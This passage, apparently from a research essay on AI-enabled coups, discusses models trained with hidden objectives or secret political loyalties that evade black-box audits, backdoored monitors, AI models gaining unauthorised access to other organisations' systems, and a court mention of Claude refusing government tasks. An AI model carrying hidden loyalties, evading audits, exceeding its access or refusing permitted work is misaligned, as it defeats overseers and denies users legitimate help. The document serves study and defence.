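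That work showed that a developer can't count on later training to remove a hidden behaviour, but it didn't show whether an investigator could find one. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit known errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model learned to do whatever it believed those systems would score highly, including things its training had never rewarded.

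Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective using a mix of methods, including searches of the data and tools that identify concepts inside the model. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective. These results are encouraging for auditors with full access, but the teams knew the model was suspect, and the objective affected its behaviour in many ordinary conversations. A loyalty that affected behaviour only during one rare event would leave fewer clues.

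Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested something closer to the political case in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained openly available models of three sizes to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to take harmful action. In other conversations it behaved like a normal assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it, at most 2.5% of similar conversations that lacked the right conditions, and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

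The researchers then audited the models from the outside, only giving them text and reading the output. They gave the auditors different amounts of information.

| What the auditors knew | Result of five standard techniques |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | Found nothing |
| Models can have secret loyalties | Found nothing |
| The condition that activates this loyalty | Found nothing |
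| The politician it favours | Worked in up to 17% of attempts, and often in none |

An automated auditing agent did little better. It could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones until it had both the politician's identity and the condition. Even then, the results were unclear because one ordinary model also gave loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts.

In theory, an auditor could test every likely principal with every likely condition. With 50 of each, there would be 2,500 combinations. Lamerton and Roger used 20 conversations per combination, and at that rate testing one model would take 50,000 conversations. The auditor would still miss any principal not on the list.

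Inspecting the training data worked better. An AI monitor rated 100 random conversations from each of several training sets, in which about 3% to 12.5% of the material was corrupted. In the least corrupted set, the monitor gave three conversations its highest level of concern, and one of them was corrupted. That is a small sample, but a single true alarm can be enough to start an investigation. An army could not inspect the data, however, if its supplier refused to share it. More careful attackers might also use data that looks innocent, which Lamerton and Roger say could defeat this defence entirely.

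The models in this experiment were loyal only in a limited sense. They gave dangerous encouragement in one kind of conversation, less reliably when the automated agent ran the conversation, and they did not plan or wait for an opportunity. A comment on *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* makes a similar point about related experiments, that subtly favouring someone is very different from reasoning strategically on that person's behalf. Even this narrow loyalty was much harder to install than a simple backdoor, which worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples. The loyalty took about 60,000 examples to reach 70%.

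Audits that measure a model's internal activity may do better. Lamerton and Roger did not try them, but they point to earlier work in which fairly simple measurements of this kind exposed sleeper agents like Hubinger's. It is still unclear whether such measurements would work on a model whose makers had trained it to evade them.

An attacker can also compromise the system that monitors a model during use. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment in which a few dozen corrupted training examples were enough to plant a backdoor in the monitor. Someone who can alter a model in training may be able to alter its monitor too.

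In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions, which looks a little like loyalty. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI called this unintended and said it came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, which someone must build in deliberately. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* gives a more serious hypothetical, in which a badly designed training process accidentally makes a model loyal to the chief executive. An army would have good reason to worry about both accidental and deliberate loyalties. It is mildly reassuring that outsiders noticed Grok's behaviour, but anyone could use Grok, while far fewer people can examine a military system.

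### What these results can say about robots

All of these experiments used models that produce text, so their results apply most directly to the parts of a military system that contain such models. The voice-control software in the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest is a likely example, since a language model is an obvious tool for interpreting spoken orders. A hidden loyalty in this software could misdirect a swarm even if the software inside each drone had none.

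The results are weaker evidence about the software that steers a robot or recognises a target. A text model receives its trigger as words, while a robot would have to detect one through cameras and radio, in bad light or smoke, and then coordinate with other machines. Banerjee and Aarne give the hypothetical example of an attacker making autonomous weapons avoid targets with a particular visual mark.

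A hidden loyalty would also be harder to conceal for long in robots than in chatbots. If robots had the same error rate as Lamerton and Roger's models, they would misbehave in about 2% of situations that resembled the planned one. If 1,000 robots each met one such situation in an exercise, about 20 would give the plot away. Ordinary patrols would cause fewer errors, and a better-resourced developer could reduce the rate. But a robot that points its gun at the wrong person in an exercise attracts more attention than a chatbot that gives one strange answer.

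The experiments show that an army cannot prove a system has no hidden loyalties by questioning it or watching it behave well. This should hold for robots too, since behavioural tests cover only the situations the testers think of. But they don't show that anyone could build a robot army that hid its loyalties for years and then acted together.

### Breaking into the robots' systems

A hacker who could break into many robots at once might take control of some and disable others, without needing the army's trust or a job at the developer. Davidson and colleagues point out that armed forces are already vulnerable to cyberattacks, but that today's robots are not autonomous or numerous enough for a hacker to carry out a coup.

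The hacking scenario depends on an attacker with much stronger cyber capabilities than the defenders. The attacker might be a small group inside an AI company or a government with exclusive access to the best AI, and could use it to find many weaknesses before anyone else knew of them. Shared software would make the attack easier, because one flaw might give access to every robot that runs it. The attacker would also have to get past the military's network defenders and the suppliers' security staff at the same time.

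The record of military cybersecurity is worrying. In 2018, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that military testers had routinely found serious weaknesses in weapon systems under development. The testers had taken control of some systems with fairly simple tools, largely without being detected. Officials responsible for the weapons dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. Armed forces have had eight years since then to fix such weaknesses, but attackers' tools have also improved.

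AI systems can now break into real computers without anyone intending it. Anthropic has described four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found three by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which a model might have reached the internet. The fourth, from January, came to light in August 2026 in records the search had missed, so a developer may not learn of a break-in by its own model for seven months. These incidents do not show that the same models could enter a protected military network.

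A large attack on an army would be much harder to overlook, because robots would stop responding or move without orders. By then, the defenders might have only hours to act. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an AI system's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to shut the system down. A delay that would be reasonable in many companies could be too long during a coup, which can succeed or fail in a single night.

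Disabling robots would be easier than directing them, and it could still decide a coup if the plotters had even a small loyal force. It would not help a lone hacker who had no one to send to seize the parliament.

Better cyber tools also help defenders, who can use them to find and repair weaknesses first. The route is therefore most dangerous when the attacker gets the tools some time before the army does. If both have them, the army has an advantage because it knows its own systems and can inspect them openly.

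### Would part of the army be enough?

An army could make all of these plans harder by buying from several suppliers, separating its command networks, testing its robots thoroughly and keeping other units ready to intervene. Davidson and colleagues recommend some of these measures. But they warn that a plotter may not need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest stayed out.

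Using several suppliers would greatly reduce the danger if a plotter needed most of the robots, but would increase it if a small share were enough. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of having a hidden loyalty. With one supplier, there is a 5% chance that someone secretly controls every robot. With five independent suppliers of equal size, the chance that at least three are compromised is only about 0.1%, and three would have to serve the same person. But the chance that at least one is compromised rises to about 23%, so if a fifth of the robots were enough for a coup, the danger would be more than four times as great as with one supplier.

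Using several suppliers therefore makes an army safer only if the robots outside the plotters' control can act against a coup, not just refuse to join it. The suppliers would also have to be independent of one another. If five robot makers all used the same company's AI, someone who compromised that AI could compromise all five makers' robots.

Separate command networks offer similar protection against a hacker or an ambitious general, either of whom might get control of only one network. But they also make it harder for the robots to work together in a war, so commanders will press for links between the networks. Separate networks protect less against a loyalty that is already in the software, because robots on different networks could all respond to the same public event without exchanging messages.

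Testers can find out whether a robot obeys a president's illegal order by giving it one in an exercise. A secret loyalty is harder to find because they may have to guess whom the robot serves and what would activate it. Lamerton and Roger's auditors mostly failed even when they knew one of the two. Months of normal service in a war would expose many faults, but not necessarily a loyalty that only a political crisis at home would activate.

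The strongest objection to the idea that a small force is enough is that rival units could oppose it. Many governments have kept presidential guards, armed police or militias partly to balance the regular army. Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) found that such forces make coups less likely to succeed. But resentment of a rival force may also lead army officers to attempt a coup, and a failed coup is more likely to turn into a civil war when two armed forces are ready to fight.

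A plotter who controlled a fifth of the robots would still have to keep the other commanders out of the fight, by bluffing them, disabling their machines or acting before they understood what was happening. Today, those commanders also have many soldiers, who can move without a network and don't share a software flaw. As an army replaces these soldiers, its ability to stop a coup by some of its robots will depend more and more on what the other robots do.

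## Could a company build a robot force of its own?

No company today could build a robot force that would defeat a state's army. One large manufacturer could make 100,000 humanoids by 2029 if its output doubled every year. But the main obstacle is that it would need a great many people to arm, supply and repair them, and any of those people could refuse or warn the authorities. A plotter who failed to take over the army's robots would therefore gain little by building others, unless machines did almost all of this support work.

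### How a private force might come about

Tom Davidson calls this route "self-built hard power" on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. A group creates its own armed forces and the industry to supply them, instead of taking over an existing army. He compares this with earlier cases in which new technology let a small force beat a larger one, such as the English archers' victory at Agincourt. The new part of his claim is that a group inside a country could develop such technology quickly and use it against its own government.

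The closest historical parallel is probably the East India Company, which conquered much of India with its own soldiers. But it had a charter from the British state, which took over its territory and troops in 1858.

Davidson and colleagues agree that nobody could build a private army in secret today, because the work takes many people a long time and the authorities would stop it long before the force could challenge a national army. Advanced AI might remove both obstacles. A single AI project could do more weapons research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Once machines could also do physical work, factories could make the weapons without employees who might alert the authorities.

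In an example from Davidson and colleagues, a company's AI systems automate AI research and then its employees' other jobs. Trillions of dollars in revenue and investment pay for factories and general-purpose robots, all for civilian use. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which attack key officials and patrol the capital. Davidson and colleagues think a chief executive who secretly built weapons from the beginning would run a greater risk and is a less plausible threat.

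A head of state or a general could also build a private force by misusing the rules for buying weapons to equip a personal guard. Davidson and colleagues mention the Defense Innovation Unit, one of the Pentagon offices behind the drone-swarm contest, as an example of military purchasing with less oversight, though not of abuse. A head of state would have an advantage over a company because the offices that license and inspect arms makers usually report to the government, but a legislature could still refuse to pay for the weapons.

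The notes to an 80,000 Hours podcast episode suggest that "maybe only 10,000 obedient military drones could seize power". Ukraine flew about 10,000 drone sorties a day in November 2025 without deciding the war. A force of that size could seize power only if it took the government by surprise and the army did not intervene.

### How many robots do companies make?

Research firms disagree about how many humanoids companies delivered in 2025. Omdia estimated about 13,000 (TechNode, 2026) and Counterpoint about 16,000 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026), while IDC (2026) counted more than 18,000. The firms may not all count the same machines. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) describes a dispute between the two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, over whether a robot with a human-like torso on wheels is a humanoid.

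Output has since grown quickly. Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). The firm had earlier forecast more than 50,000 for the whole year, as The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reported.

Chinese companies make most humanoid robots, although their exact share is uncertain. One bank estimated it at 95% for 2025, while the state news agency Xinhua put it at about eight in ten, or 14,400 robots, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). A research firm put the share above 97% for the first half of 2026, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The American makers Apptronik, Figure AI and Agility Robotics shipped only tens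 of units in 2025, according to IDC data in IT Brief Australia. The companies with the most humanoids therefore answer to the Chinese state, while much of the public worry is about American technology leaders, whose companies have few.

Most of these robots don't do work that would help an army. By Counterpoint's count for early 2026, about a third went to entertainment and shows, 27% to research and data collection, and 19% to guiding visitors. Another 12.8% went to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics.

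Tesla has built far fewer of its Optimus humanoid robots than it planned. Musk said in January 2025 that Tesla would build 10,000 that year, according to International Business Times Australia's *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* (2026). By March he was talking about 5,000, and the company later cut this to 2,000, according to heise online's *Optimus Bot* (2025). By August Tesla had built a few hundred, according to unnamed sources cited in Quartz's *Tesla's big bet on humanoid robots may be hitting a wall* (2025), but Electrek (2026) found no evidence of even that many. Musk admitted in January 2026 that Tesla's factories were not using Optimus "in a material way".

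Production has picked up since then. Insiders told The Information, a technology news site, that Tesla was making several hundred robots a week in August 2026 and wanted to exceed 1,000 by the end of the year, according to Infobae's *Tesla ya fabrica cientos de Optimus a la semana* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reported in October that Musk's target for the end of 2027 is 20,000 a week, or about a million a year. Tesla has not published the number it has built, according to Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026). Tesla's record is a reason to doubt the target dates, but several hundred robots a week would already put it among the largest makers.

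Anyone who wanted many armed machines quickly would probably choose flying drones, as the chief executive does in Davidson and colleagues' example. Ukraine's Defence Ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, at least 200 times the number of humanoid robots that companies shipped worldwide that year. Humanoids matter to the argument mainly because they might one day do the work of the people who build, load and repair other machines.

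### What would the robots cost?

The cost of running a humanoid robot could fall from about $18 an hour to less than $1, under the assumptions in Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025). Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, starts with a $100,000 robot that works day and night for three years, or about 26,000 hours. The table adds up his figures.

| Cost per hour | $100,000 robot, early 2025 | $10,000 robot, after mass production |
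|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $3.80 | $0.38 |
| Maintenance, at a third of the price per year | $3.80 | $0.38 |
| Electricity | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Running the AI | $10.00 | $0.01 |
| Total | About $17.60 | About $0.80 |

Todd expects the price of the hardware to fall by about 20% each time production doubles, as the price of solar power did. After ten doublings, a robot would cost about 11% (0.8¹⁰) of its original price. He also assumes that AI becomes about three times as efficient every year, which would cut the $10 to about a cent in six years. If a robot eventually cost $2,000, the total could be less than $0.20 an hour.

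These are rough estimates for a robot that can replace a worker, which no company sells yet, and they assume a long working life. Ukrainian ground robots near Kupiansk survive three or four missions, so in a war the purchase price would matter more than the hourly cost.

Unitree has cut the price of its humanoid robots from more than $50,000 to $27,300 in 12 to 18 months, according to SemiAnalysis, although buyers don't consider them very reliable or useful for much beyond entertainment and research. At that price, 100,000 robots would cost about $2.7 billion, which a large technology company could afford.

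### Building 100,000 robots

AgiBot shipped 5,168 humanoids in 2025 by Omdia's count, more than any other company. Nothing suggests that AgiBot wants an army, but suppose a company started at that level of output, doubled it every year and kept every robot.

| Year | Robots made that year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,168 | 5,168 |
| 2026 | 10,336 | 15,504 |
| 2027 | 20,672 | 36,176 |
| 2028 | 41,344 | 77,520 |
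| 2029 | 82,688 | 160,208 |

The total would pass 100,000 in 2029, after four doublings. AgiBot is growing faster than this. It shipped about 9,700 robots in the first half of 2026, and its share of Counterpoint's third-quarter total implies another 4,600. At 30% growth a year, which Todd treats as a lower bound because many large companies have sustained it, the total would not pass 100,000 until 2032.

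A company that kept all its robots would have nothing to sell, so it would need another source of income for years. And the total counts only bodies. It leaves out most of what makes an army:

- The robots would need weapons and ammunition. If each one fired 300 rounds, the force would use 30 million.
- They would need energy. An Optimus uses about 0.3 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them would draw 30 megawatts. A factory could supply that, but it would be much harder to recharge robots every few hours across a hostile city.
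- They would need spare parts and replacements. If robots last three years, those from 2025 and 2026 would have worn out by the end of 2029, which would leave about 145,000 even without any fighting.
- They would need communications that the government could not jam or switch off. SpaceX has its own satellites, but most robot makers depend on other companies' networks.
- They would need training. Optimus has difficulty when a task changes slightly, and it can take several days to learn even a fairly simple new one, according to Infobae.

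The robots would also need crews. The earlier estimate for a Ukrainian brigade was about 90 people for 56 supply robots. At that ratio, 100,000 robots would need about 160,000 people. A company that hired that many people for an illegal seizure of power would still have to persuade them to take part.

The US Army has about 450,000 soldiers on active duty, and Zelenskyy said in January 2025 that Ukraine's forces numbered 880,000. A humanoid that carries 20 kilograms and can't yet fight is much less useful to an army than a soldier, so even 100,000 of them would be far weaker than either force.

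The comparison with drones is worse for the company. Ukraine's drones attacked or destroyed about 81,500 targets in November 2025. At that rate, a similar drone force could hit 100,000 robots in a little over five weeks, and sooner if the robots gathered in a few places to charge.

### Why a government would probably stop it

Tesla's experience shows how hard it is to keep a robot factory secret. The company did not publish its output, but insiders gave The Information weekly production rates and described misaligned parts and faulty touch sensors. According to KultureGeek's *Tesla produit des centaines de robots Optimus par semaine*, some employees objected to wearing suits that recorded their movements, or refused to wear them, because they believed they were training their replacements. Workers who discovered a hidden weapons line would have a much stronger reason to speak out.

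A company also needs permission to make weapons. In the United States, manufacturers of guns and explosives need federal licences, and inspectors can visit their premises. A company that ignored the law would still have to buy propellant and explosives and test armed robots without anyone reporting it.

Governments can take over companies in an emergency, as the US government did with the railways in December 1917. This power has limits. When President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to avert a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he had acted without authority. But a private army would give a government far stronger grounds than a strike, and Congress could pass a law authorizing the takeover.

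If the company resisted, the government would still have its armed forces. Nuclear weapons would help less than their power suggests, since the government could hardly use them against robots in its own capital. Aircraft, artillery and drones would be more useful because they could destroy factories, power lines and charging stations, disabling many more robots than they hit directly.

Foreign suppliers could also stop a build-up. Tesla depends on rare-earth magnets from China, and limited supplies are one of its unsolved problems, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). An American company that planned to overthrow its government would need China to keep sending parts. China might be willing to help weaken a rival, but the company would then depend on a foreign state. A Chinese company would find it easier to get parts but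 harder to hide its plans from its own government.

### Where those defences could fail

A company could avoid the need for weapons licences and much of the secrecy by making civilian robots and repurposing them later. Humanoid robots suit this plan because their hands could, in principle, pick up weapons made for people. The company might not even need to keep the robots. If it could still change their software after selling them, it might try to command them.

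Today such an order would reach robots that have no weapons and that their owners could switch off. Most of the world's humanoids are scattered among shops, laboratories and exhibitions, and AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks in China by the end of 2026, according to IT之家. The danger would be greater if one company's robots ran warehouses, ports and power stations, because they would already be inside important facilities and a government would find it hard to shut them down without serious disruption.

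Governments may also tolerate a dangerous company because they need it. Russia helped to create the Wagner Group, a private military company, paid for it, and used its fighters in Ukraine. In June 2023 Wagner troops occupied a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and drove towards Moscow, but their leader called them back within about a day. Wagner had been getting its ammunition from the Russian state, and a robot company would need its own supplies to fight for longer than Wagner did.

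Even a government that saw the danger might act too slowly. Davidson and colleagues point out that major antitrust cases often take years, and that US law allows a monopoly as long as the company does not behave anti-competitively. A chief executive could also spread assets among subsidiaries and lobby for delays. Davidson and colleagues also consider a company that never uses force, but grows faster than the rest of the economy until it owns most of the country's resources and in effect governs it. Weapons licences and inspections would not prevent this.

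A private robot force is much more plausible if robots can build more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes an early phase in which AI directs large numbers of human workers, followed by fully autonomous robot factories. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make production grow two to ten times as fast as in the past. If output doubled every two months instead of every year, the company in the example would need about 14 months to make 100,000 robots, and an antitrust case might not reach trial in that time.

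Existing car factories could speed this up further. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, and Todd puts their average weight at 1,500 kilograms. If factories could turn half that weight into 80-kilogram robots, they would make more than 800 million a year. He thinks this might be possible in under five years. At that rate the world would make 100,000 robots in just over an hour.

The calculation treats a robot as equivalent to a fraction of a car, but a robot also needs precise motors, touch sensors and magnets, and Todd says these parts could become the bottleneck. In the Second World War, which Todd uses as a comparison, carmakers took years to switch to making aircraft and tanks, and they did so openly, with government orders and huge workforces. If factories can't be converted, Todd calculates that production would have to double every year for 17 years to go from 10,000 robots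 a year to a billion.

In Forethought's order of events, AI first directs many human workers and only later replaces them. If that order is right, the workers will see what the company is building, and governments will have time to inspect it before the workers are gone and the build-up becomes hard to notice.

The argument therefore depends most on the assumption that machines can do a company's physical work without people. If they can, the company needs no crews, has fewer employees who could expose it and can grow much faster. Otherwise, it would have to recruit well over 100,000 people to run a force of that size, and a government would have years to respond.

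Current robots are far from meeting this condition. Workers still manually assemble more than 100 small parts in the hands and forearms of each Optimus. Many industrial customers expect machines to work 99.99% of the time. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Agility has achieved this in some specific applications but not in general-purpose work. Fast progress in AI could improve the robots' software before their hands, batteries and magnet supply improve.

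Even full automation would not be enough if the government had it too. A state with similar AI and factories could build robots as quickly, and it would already have an army. The company would need a long lead in AI and robotics, and the government would have to let it keep that lead while the company's factories multiplied.

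## Should developers or governments decide how AI is used in weapons?

A company can refuse to supply something an army needs, even if it could never defeat that army. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's product from certain government systems or contracts. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide which lawful weapons its army uses. But terms that allow "any lawful use" set only a weak limit when the government asking for them also decides what is lawful. A supplier's refusal may then be one of the few obstacles left, although a government can easily get around it.

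### From contract to ultimatum

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history, mostly from undisputed facts, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Court papers call the Pentagon the "Department of War", the name the Trump administration prefers.

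Anthropic gave the armed forces more freedom than it gave commercial customers, including permission to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the department accepted these limits for about two years. It also cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting.

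In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

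Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two restrictions. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. Better models and more testing could in principle remove that objection. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and a more reliable model would make that problem worse.

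Relations deteriorated after a US military operation overseas. Anthropic submitted media reports that identified it as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to another Pentagon supplier. Amodei later told the department that his company had no objection, but officials said the episode made them doubt they could rely on Claude in a crisis.

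At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Amodei's concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

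Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He agreed that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The next afternoon, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also told every company that does business with the armed forces to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

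The Pentagon gave itself six months to phase out Claude and kept using the model in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. On 4 March Anthropic received formal notice of the designation under two laws. That morning Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him new contract language and wrote that he thought the two sides were "very close here".

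### Two laws and two results

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under one of the laws. The other case went to Lin's court in San Francisco.

The two courts disagreed from the start. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude". On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference with military supplies during a war.

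In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand, and broken the law under which it made the designation. She rejected a claim that Trump's order had violated the separation of powers. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, although at least one press report credited her with the majority opinion.

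| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Concern in 2010 about attacks on defence systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
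| Notice to the supplier | The law requires notice to Congress, not to the supplier beforehand | Before the decision, unless national security makes it urgent |
| Court and result | Lin struck down the designation | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation |

Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the wording. Lin held that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary bent on sabotage. Katsas held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. He reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but found them irrelevant, and said it had "no quarrel" with the California result.

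Henderson thought the majority had read the word "manipulate" too broadly. According to PJ Media's summary of her dissent, nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" show that Congress meant deliberate subversion, not a manufacturer openly building limits into its own product. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

Suppose a company openly designs its targeting software not to list hospitals as targets. This creates no supply-chain risk on Henderson's reading, because the company has not hidden or subverted anything. On the majority's reading, the company has manipulated what the software does, so an agency could exclude the company if the agency head also found that national security required this and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

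The courts also disagreed about free speech, which the wording doesn't explain. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin found that the public criticism was a substantial motive, and that the government had not shown it would have done the same without that criticism. They differed partly because Lin was also judging Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott, which went much further than removing Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

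The documents Lin cites support her view of the motive. The department's four-page risk memo says the danger grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. In April the White House was also discussing cooperation on Mythos, Anthropic's new model, which would be odd if officials believed the company was a saboteur. The majority's view also has some support, because the demand for all lawful uses came months before the public argument. Anthropic's refusal probably explains why the Pentagon wanted to replace Claude, but not why Hegseth told defence contractors to stop buying from Anthropic for unrelated work.

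There was also disagreement about how much control Anthropic still had. Lin found that it could not see the department's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. To change anything, the company would have to supply a new model, which the department and its cloud providers would test first. Unlike SpaceX with Starlink, it could not switch off a service during a battle. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had such access, but the D.C. Circuit considered it enough that the company trained Claude and might supply updates.

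The D.C. Circuit also noted that Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once. One known case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, involved the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The refusals are evidence that trained limits can interfere with legitimate work, but they are weaker evidence that Anthropic would disable a weapon.

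For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the rest of the government can still buy it. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and even if the court rehears the case, it could reach the same result.

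### What the other developers accepted

OpenAI, Google and xAI all accepted some version of the clause that Anthropic refused. Their agreements differ in what other terms they contain and who can enforce those terms.

xAI agreed in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Grok models for all lawful purposes in classified systems, and it announced no exceptions of its own. This gives the government the most freedom, at least on paper.

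OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. It said it shared Anthropic's two limits and had added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract language it published allows the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, and bars them from directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. US policy already allows some weapons to attack without a further human decision, so this limit is narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI said the contract fixes the rules in force when it signed, so that the Pentagon couldn't weaken the limit by rewriting its policy. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

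OpenAI also said that it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety software and involve employees with security clearances. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He was writing about a rival on the day he lost the government's business, which is a reason to discount his opinion somewhat. If OpenAI's safeguards work as described, it may be more able to block a use in practice than Anthropic was, because Anthropic had stricter terms but no way to see whether the Pentagon followed them.

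According to press reports in April, Google's agreement for classified work covers any lawful government purpose. It reportedly states that Google's AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it also reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. If so, the statement about surveillance and weapons records an intention and would be hard to enforce.

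Many employees disagreed with their companies. In late February, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter that urged their leaders to join in refusing the Pentagon's demands. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March and said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. In April, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to turn down classified military work.

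Employees also filed briefs in the lawsuits. Lin cites one by 38 people from major AI companies, who wrote that the government's actions would "chill" professional debate about the risks of AI. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed another in the D.C. Circuit, in a personal capacity. Their companies still signed military contracts, which suggests that employees have limited influence over such contracts when their employers are competing for them.

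### The argument against a company veto

An army exists to carry out the policy of a government that voters can remove. Nobody outside Anthropic elected Amodei or can dismiss him, and he doesn't see the intelligence that a defence secretary sees. If he could forbid a lawful operation, he would hold public power without being accountable to the public, however good his judgement.

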